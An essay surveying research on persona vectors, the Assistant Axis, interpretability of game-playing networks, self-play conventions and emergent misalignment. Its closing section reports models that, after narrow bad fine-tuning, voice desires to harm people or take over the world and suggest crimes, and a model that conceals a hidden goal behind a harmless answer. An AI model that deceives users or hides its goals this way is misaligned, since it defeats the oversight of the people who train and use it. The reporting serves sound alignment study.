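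Lambert illustrates steering with a vector for "evil". At $\alpha=0.5$ the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. The vector can also be used to predict, from the activations at the end of a prompt, how strongly the answer will show the trait. Lambert also describes work by Feng and colleagues, who made ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. For nine of the ten, the model's personality scores changed almost linearly with $\alpha$. Adding the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors together raised the model's scores for both openness and extraversion.

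In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, then looked for the directions in the models' activations along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as ghosts and tricksters, to professional ones, such as analysts and reviewers. The default Assistant was close to the professional extreme. They defined the Assistant Axis as a model's average activations when it answers as the default Assistant, minus its average over all the roles.

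Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis as a safeguard. Whenever a model's activations fell below a typical Assistant value $\tau$ on the axis, they raised them to $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 5 and the current value is 3, for example, the correction moves the activations 2 units along the axis. The team tested this on prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character. These prompts had worked on the unmodified models between 65% and 89% of the time. The correction cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

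The axis measures how far a character is from the Assistant, not whether the character is good or bad. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. This distance is useful to developers mainly because the region near the Assistant is safe.

Both kinds of direction seem to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues added the axis from post-trained models to two models that had only been pretrained. These models then described themselves more often as people in helpful occupations, such as therapists and consultants. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 saved versions of the model OLMo-3 7B to examine when trait vectors first appear. A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably follow a system prompt, so they described a character called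 Alex, who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do if he found a neighbour's wallet.

The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors could steer the finished, post-trained model, although their cosine similarity to the later vectors was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The evil vector reached nearly its full effect early, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus 8B, vectors were already present in the earliest available version, 1.4% of the way through training.

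This is good evidence for the persona selection model's claim that post-training works with traits the network already has, but the effects were not always large. In one comparison across three styles of text, the evil vector raised a judge's score by about 13 points out of 100.

The method also depends on language at nearly every step. Someone describes a trait, the model writes text that expresses it, and another language model judges the result. The second step works only because the model has learned what the description means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could not extract a vector at the earliest stages of OLMo-3's training because the model could not yet write coherent text. They point out that the traits may have existed before their method could detect them. AlphaZero never learns to write, so the method could not detect its traits even if it had them.

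### A vector for cheese

Researchers studying an agent without language have to create the contrast another way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) created it by changing what was in the agent's world. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. The network received a picture of the maze and earned a reward only for reaching the cheese.

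During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes passed it by on the way to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divided, predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the length of the route, so the network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in the picture, even if walls made the route long.

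To make a "cheese vector", Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Subtracting the vector made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, made the network more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do so.

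The cheese vector seems to carry information about where the cheese is, which the agent then uses in pursuing it. If the vector represented something like appetite, adding it should have made the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often had the same effect as if the network did not perceive the cheese at that location. An agent that does not perceive the cheese may stop pursuing it without any change in how strongly it is drawn to cheese.

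Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze and contain 32,768 numbers in total. The team found that 11 of these grids tracked the cheese. When the researchers set a single number in one grid to a high value, the agent often walked toward the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there.

Control was still partial, and the agent was hard to steer to places far from its usual route to the top-right corner. On small mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct route to a chosen square was 0.647 when one grid was changed and 0.695 when all 11 were. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

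### Plans in a chess network

Researchers have also found signs of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its search program, so it had to choose a move in one pass. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook.

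Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. For every puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, to see which squares affected the network's choice. One important square was the destination of the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations could cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%, while most other squares had far less effect.

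A simple probe could identify that later move 92% of the time. The network therefore represented a move it had not yet made and used it to choose the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several lines of play. Bush and colleagues (2025) reported planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

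Other work on game-playing networks concerns knowledge of the game. McGrath and colleagues found familiar concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted further concepts from it and taught them to chess grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some of the concepts in a network trained from scratch.

Researchers have found goals in the maze network, plans in Leela and concepts in AlphaZero. These help explain particular choices, but a bold player and a timid one could share the same goal, see the same line of play and understand the same concepts.

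### Caution in the last layers

A later study of Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), came closer to finding a trait. It applied the logit lens to the same network that Jenner and colleagues had examined. This technique passes the activations from an intermediate layer to the output stage, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped computing there.

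In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. The network usually chose a quiet move instead of a check or a capture. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

The team repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that look-ahead was working much as usual, so lack of foresight does not explain the errors. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of who was winning was also more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

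Sandmann and colleagues then measured how much weight each layer gave to human chess concepts such as king safety and threats. The later layers increasingly favoured safer concepts over aggressive ones. When the team steered the network against this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The network avoided sacrifices even where they were the best moves, which is evidence of caution. Its training had not favoured the quiet moves in these positions, since the training target, according to Sandmann and colleagues, would have put almost all its weight on the solution. The network seems to have learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most positions, and applied it in some where it was wrong. Overall, the last layers do far more good than harm. In the team's tournament, the final layer alone raised the network's rating by about 600 points.

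The choice of puzzles may make the network look more cautious than it is. Most of the puzzles have forceful solutions, so a wrong answer will often be a quieter move. This makes it hard to detect the opposite mistake, in which late layers replace a good quiet move with an unsound attack. It also means that almost any push toward forceful moves might recover some of the solutions. To show that caution is a trait, researchers would also need to steer the network in ordinary positions and find that it played more boldly there. They would need several training runs to learn whether some networks are more cautious than others.

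The result is therefore weaker than a persona vector for caution would be, but it suggests that a disposition can arise from self-play, affect moves that the reward did not favour, and respond to intervention.

### Absent or unlabelled

Researchers have found many trait directions in language models, but their findings from agents trained from scratch are mostly about goals, plans and the game. These agents may have no general traits, or they may have traits that are hard to look for because researchers lack the labels.

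Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own evidence. They report that post-trained language models reuse many representations from pretraining, but add that these may be easier to interpret than representations learned from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find the reused ones, which would make a language model look more like a collection of human characters than it is. They call this a streetlight effect, after the person who searches for lost keys only where there is light. The same effect would make a from-scratch agent seem to have fewer traits than it does, because it learned all its representations without human examples.

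Besides lacking labels, researchers can't vary AlphaZero's caution while keeping the chess position fixed. To make a persona vector for caution, they would want to compare the network's activations when it is cautious and when it is bold in the same position. But the same network always produces the same activations for the same input, and AlphaZero has no system prompt to change. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, could have different characters answer the same question, and Mini and colleagues could remove the cheese from a maze without changing the maze itself.

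Researchers could compare positions in which AlphaZero attacked with positions in which it defended. But the two groups would also differ in where the pieces stood, and the resulting direction might reflect little more than that difference. The standard method could therefore miss a trait in AlphaZero even if researchers knew which word they wanted to test.

A steady disposition also doesn't need its own direction. If a chess network, unlike a language model, plays the same character in every game, its caution can be a fixed feature of the weights, with no internal variable that goes up and down. People could still predict its moves from its caution, but they would have no ready-made dial to turn. (Sandmann and colleagues' result suggests that they might be able to improvise one.)

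Some tools, such as the sparse autoencoder, do not require researchers to choose a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many separate features, each active only some of the time. People then name the features by looking at the inputs that activate them. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy and sarcasm that are active on text in which people behave that way. In a chess network, people might quickly recognise a feature that responds to trapped bishops, but a feature for patience would be harder to recognise because patience shows in a series of choices and may not be visible on any single board.

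Researchers can discover traits they weren't looking for, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with wall-following habits in their maze agents. But they found those habits in the observer network's activations, which does not show that any of the agents had a variable representing which wall to follow.

A better experiment would use differences between training runs instead of descriptions. Suppose a comparison of 20 separately trained chess networks shows that networks 3 and 8 differ consistently in a way that nobody can name. Researchers could then search for a direction that, when added to network 8's activations, makes it choose moves the way network 3 does. They would have to search within network 8 because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently, so a direction copied from network 3 would probably mean nothing in network 8.

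Researchers would find the direction using only openings, then test it in endgames. If it also made network 8 choose more like network 3 there, network 8 would have a general setting that affects both phases of the game, even if people have no word for it. If it worked only in openings, the difference between the networks would look more like a collection of separate habits. With enough pairs of networks, researchers could see whether a few directions account for most of the differences, as they would if the agents had traits.

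Failing to find a trait would mean little unless the procedure could find one known to be there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' driving network could test this, because its designers gave it the weights that make a vehicle careful or reckless. Researchers could treat copies with different weights as different drivers, hide the weights from whoever runs the search, and see whether a direction found on one set of streets also works on another. If the search succeeded there but failed in the chess networks, that would be evidence that the chess networks have no general traits. If it succeeded in both, people could watch chess games played with a direction added and see whether they agreed on a name for it.

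## Conduct that people cannot read, and what human data restores

People who work alongside an agent will seldom be able to inspect its activations, so they have to predict what it will do from its behavior, often quickly, as when two cars reach a junction together. Human strangers can usually predict each other because they have learned the same customs, but an agent trained from scratch has learned its customs from copies of itself.

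The best-known successes of self-play are weak evidence about whether unreadable conduct causes trouble, because most come from games in which an opponent doesn't need to understand the agent.

### Why chess hides the problem

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, the first player's equilibrium strategy $x$ guarantees an average result of at least some value $v$, whatever the opponent does. The second player's strategy $y$ guarantees that the first player gets no more than $v$.

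Suppose two laboratories train agents separately and reach different equilibria, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$. If $x$ then plays against $y'$, $x$ guarantees the first player at least $v$ and $y'$ limits the first player to at most $v$. The result is therefore exactly $v$, and neither agent does worse because it is unfamiliar with the other's habits.

A convention is an arbitrary pattern of behavior that works only with partners who share it. For example, traffic can flow safely whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into an oncoming driver who keeps right.

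A human's mistake can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the human's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a shared 8 points, but the human makes the wrong move and the pair gets 1, the worst possible result.

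Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that self-play cannot guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power and memory. For example, they write, agents that invented a language for talking to copies of themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English.

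### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings, such as "play your newest card". The game ends after three misplayed cards, which players call bombing out.

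In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. They then measured how well each agent played with itself and with the other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
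| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

(Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether its own cards are safe to play or discard.)

The plain self-play agents played nearly perfectly with copies of themselves but were almost useless when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

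A team cannot score 24 in Hanabi unless each player anticipates the other very well. The agents' behaviour must therefore be highly regular, and a copy of the agent can predict it. This behaviour passes the test of prediction for an observer who knows the agents' conventions, but it fails the test of recognisability because people do not know them.

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, without talking, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point every time. If they are paired with strangers who separately settled on one of the nine, they will match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Strangers can agree on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained by ordinary self-play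 would never choose it.

Other-Play makes arbitrary choices unprofitable during training. If $J$ is the team's expected score and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as one of the 120 ways to swap the colours in Hanabi. If one player sees blue where the other sees red, a code in which blue means "discard" stops working, but a code that uses ranks still works because ranks have a fixed order.

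Agents trained this way use hints that people can understand. Hu and colleagues found that one of their agents mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to prepare for a later hint about rank. Experienced players do not usually play like this, but they can follow it. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's rank to mean "play it", and calls such an agent Rank Bot. To train a version that used colours, its creators had to add a reward of 0.25 for each colour hint during part of training, and even then different runs gave inconsistent results.

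Other-Play removes only the codes that change when labels are swapped in the ways its designers specify. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours does not change this code, because all the colours mean the same thing.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with a self-play agent and one with an Other-Play agent. They averaged 9.15 points and bombed out in 85% of games with the self-play agent, compared with 15.75 points and 45% with the Other-Play agent. On identical decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times out of 20 and lower three times.

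The self-play agent in this test was a relatively compatible one, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed. It scored less than half of that with people, so agents that play well together may still be hard for people to follow. The Other-Play agent's score is also modest compared with that of a program hand-coded to play well with people, which averaged about 15 in an earlier study that Hu and colleagues mention.

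### Better partners without human data

In the video game Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward. In one scene, a pot still needs an onion and a finished soup needs a dish. The human is better placed to fetch the onion but seems to be going for a dish. An agent that assumes its partner plays optimally expects the human to fetch the onion, so it also goes for a dish, and nobody fills the pot.

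Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the games to train an imitation model as a practice partner and the other half to train a second model as a stand-in for people in tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even a plain imitation model when paired with the stand-in. Agents that learned from reward while practising with the imitation partner did much better. In a study with real people, the agents trained with human data again did better in most kitchens, but by less.

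This made human data look necessary, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, then trained a better partner by varying the artificial partners it practised with. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 self-play agents from different random seeds and saved a copy of each before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. They then froze these 96 copies and trained a new agent to earn as much reward as possible with all of them.

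Partners trained from different seeds had different conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. Partners taken from different stages of training had different levels of skill. Since the partners could not change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

The team tested the Fictitious Co-Play agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners and earned ten cents for every soup. After every two games, they rated which partner they preferred. The agent delivered significantly more soups with people than agents trained through self-play, in a population that trained together, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred it to all three.

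The preference over the agent trained with the human model was the weakest of the three ($p=0.047$). If people had no preference, a difference this large would appear by chance in about one of 21 such studies. People also preferred the agent trained with the human model to one from the population that trained together, although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. Human data may therefore have made that agent more agreeable in a way the score did not measure.

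The agent needed to train with partners at different levels of skill. When Strouse and colleagues used only the fully trained partners, the average number of soups delivered with a stand-in for a human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. More partners also helped, but little beyond 32 training runs. The average was 8.4 with four runs, 10.6 with 32, and 10.8 with 128.

(Human data did have a small part in the project. One of the groups of test partners that guided the team's choice of agents was a model of human play. The agent itself never trained with it.)

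This is the strongest evidence against the view that an agent has to imitate people to work well with them. The agent mostly seems to have succeeded by adjusting to people, so they had less need to understand it. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved. In kitchens with two pots, the agent used both about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. An agent that kept to one pot would have been easier to predict but harder to work with.

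Like any reward learner that meets players of unknown types, the agent needs to represent its partner's character but does not need to have a character of its own.

The range of people the method can work with also depends on the partners in its training pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested the method in a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had learned to maximise the same reward, so none of them favoured tomatoes. Strouse and colleagues anticipated this kind of limitation, warning that the method may produce poor partners if people approach a task differently from what the reward implies, and that complex games might need an unrealistically large pool.

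*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which trains an agent to cope with a varied set of conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human partner had ($p=0.045$). The study also compared 5,000 situations from these games with CoMeDi's set of conventions. A single convention was more likely than not in only 2,349 of them, so learning one human convention would probably not have been enough.

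### A foreign way of playing Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about war in Europe in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Players write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs help from others to advance. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the supporting order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to guess each other's plans from the moves.

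Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this game by self-play without human data. They first tested the method on a two-player version. Even though top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked, it won 87% of the points in 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. But another agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of the time, so DORA had not reached a true equilibrium. Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee of safety applies to ideal play and only roughly to a trained network.

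The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one copy of an agent among six copies of another and recorded the single copy's share of the points. Seven equally good players would each get 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, had learned from human games and looked one move ahead.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
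| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent trained further from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent trained further from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did somewhat worse than average among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot was nearly wiped out among DORAs. DORA still beat weaker imitators, scoring 22.8% among copies of an older program called DipNet.

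The two DORA runs used the same method and learned from no human games, yet each did badly among copies of the other, worse than DORA had done among SearchBots. Each run seems to have settled on one of many possible sets of conventions, which puts any player who follows different ones at a disadvantage among its copies. DORA's trouble with human-like players therefore does not show that it has a distinctively inhuman character.

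### A penalty for leaving human conventions

The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, also learned through self-play, but with a KL penalty toward an imitation model trained to predict human moves. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, as $\beta$ does in post-training. The same reweighting formula gives the best policy for a single decision with fixed values. Suppose people choose plan A 90% of the time, plan B 9% and plan C 1%. Plans A and B have equal value, and C's value is 0.05 higher.

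| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| λ = 0.01 | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| λ = 0.0001 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

A small $\lambda$ lets the agent adopt a better plan that people rarely use. But A remains ten times as likely as B at every setting, because both earn the same reward. Conventions are often choices between equally rewarded options, so even a weak penalty can preserve the human choice. This preference then reinforces itself, because if the other players in training usually choose A, supporting A earns more reward than supporting B.

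The penalty pulls the agent slightly toward imitating people, which affects its choices most when its options have nearly equal reward. During play, Diplodocus assumes values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 for the other players but normally uses 0.0001 for its own moves, so it models them as following human habits more closely than it does. On the first turn it uses 0.01 for its own moves, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

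Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. An agent trained only to play well against the imitation model averaged 23% and came sixth. Because the margins of error are wide, Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the agent that came sixth.

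Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which agent was which. All three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus. Their preference is closer to a judgement of character than a score is, but they also thought Diplodocus was the strongest agent, and may have wanted a strong ally regardless of its character.

An imitation prior can wear away during later training unless something preserves it. Another agent in the comparison, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. As training went on, it got worse at predicting human moves. In games among a mixed population of programs, it scored 15%, close to DORA's 13% and far below the 28% and 29% of the two versions of Diplodocus.

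### Half an hour of human driving

Diplomacy has a large archive of human games, but recordings of human driving are expensive to collect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data a driving agent needs. They trained agents by self-play in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained each policy for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

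For most policies, they added a KL penalty toward an imitation model, the anchor, trained on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recorded driving. They then had each policy control one car in scenes where everyone else followed the paths real road users had taken.

| Human driving used | Collisions the agent caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
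| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 60 times as much data reduced them little further. A model trained by imitation on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. But every policy anchored to a model of human driving left the road more often than the policy without an anchor. With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions also rose, perhaps because the anchor modeled human driving too poorly.

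A little human data can plausibly have a large effect if it only has to select a convention. Choosing between the left and right side of the road takes one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The agent can learn to stay on that side through self-play. Real traffic has many more conventions, but an agent would still need far less information to choose among workable ones than to learn how to drive.

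In videos, the anchored policies also kept longer gaps than the policy without human data, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. They took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for the policy without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute that policy's faster finish to the discount factor, which favours early rewards. People generally want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. The anchored policies' remaining collisions were also less severe. The change in speed on impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of collisions with human data, compared with 23.3% without it.

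Anchoring an agent to human data gives it several habits that nobody has to define. One is giving way at junctions, which Sisask and colleagues found hard to specify.

Most of this evidence comes from recordings, and a recorded driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent. Nobody in the study had to share a road with the agent or predict what it would do. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

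On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, the score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. The model trained on 52 days of driving reached 0.755 but crashed more. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore uses a large model of human traffic to reward human-like driving during self-play. This may capture more of how people drive, but it requires much more human data.

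*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a simulated human body. Training with recordings of human motion made its movements look more natural but somewhat reduced the reward it earned. Many ways of walking get a body across a room, and a reward for getting there does not favour the ones that people use.

### Familiar conventions or a character

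The anchored drivers are somewhat like a persona. They left longer gaps, drove more slowly and gave way more often, although the reward included no term for any of these behaviors. The behaviors presumably appeared together because they occur together in human driving. A passenger might reasonably call such a driver considerate and use the word to predict what it would do at the next junction.

However, the anchor gives the probability of each action from the current observation alone, without a history of earlier actions, so it can do little to distinguish one kind of driver from another. If half the drivers in the data are patient and half are hurried, it learns roughly their average in each situation, and the penalty pulls the policy toward that average. The agent learns one familiar way of driving, but nothing in the method gives it separate patient and hurried styles to choose between.

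Diplodocus has an adjustable parameter, $\lambda$, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe each value as a "type" of player. These types differ only in how closely they follow typical human play, so changing $\lambda$ cannot make the agent more loyal to its allies while keeping it equally human in other respects. Similarly, a partner can learn from Rank Bot's name how to read its hints, but not whether it will gamble when the team is one mistake from losing.

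The amount of human data needed therefore depends on what people want to restore. Half an hour of data may be enough for driving conventions, and the experiments in Hanabi and Overcooked show that designers can sometimes do without human data by removing arbitrary codes or by training an agent to adapt. These studies mostly measured how well people and agents performed together, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people could predict the agents' actions.

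Training agents with a range of characters would require an anchor that distinguishes between people, as Maia-2 distinguishes between chess players of different strengths. To learn temperaments, the anchor would need recordings of many people, with enough from each person to reveal what stays the same across situations. The driving data came in nine-second clips, and Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recording car's path from each one. Thirty minutes of this data is about 200 clips, which can show how people usually drive at a junction but not how one patient driver behaves all day.

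## Harmful conduct without an imitated villain

A driving agent learned to give way by training on recordings of ordinary drivers. A language model trains on text that also describes liars, tyrants and murderous computers, and a small amount of bad training can make it behave like those characters.

### From insecure code to a bad character

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Marks and colleagues, this kind of training leads models to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice "emergent misalignment." *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but had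 an educational purpose. The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model had been trained only on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

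Reinforcement learning could also cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for inaccurate answers, and it became more misaligned as training went on. A reward is a single number per answer, which is far too little information to describe a whole personality. The team suggests that the training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

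They looked for that representation by using a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after bad training and tested them by steering. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

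Other features that controlled misalignment were related to sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice. So the kind of bad advice seems to affect which bad character appears. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After a few dozen small training steps on correct health advice, a model misaligned by training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. One would expect this if training had shifted weight between characters that were already available.

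In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with the features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. A match does not prove that the document created the feature, but these stories are the kind of source the persona selection model predicts.

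Claude Opus 4 concealed its paperclip goal, as characters with such goals usually do in stories. It reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless the model mentioned it, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Anthropic included a request to cheat in its training prompts. This is an example of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards.

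Suppose a model gives a malicious assistant a weight of 1% and a helpful one 99%. When the user hasn't asked for insecure code, the malicious assistant writes it half the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. A single insecure answer then raises the malicious assistant's weight to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. If the user asks for insecure code and both assistants comply 90% of the time, an insecure answer is equally likely from either, so the weight stays at 1%.

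Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the request in the system prompt. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues then tried the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained cheating on tasks, and the third contained harmless but eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The researchers think the prompt makes the training data less surprising, so training puts less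 pressure on the model to change its conduct in general.

Some later prompts, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. Inoculation also depended on the wording of the prompt used in training. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar one without that mention failed.

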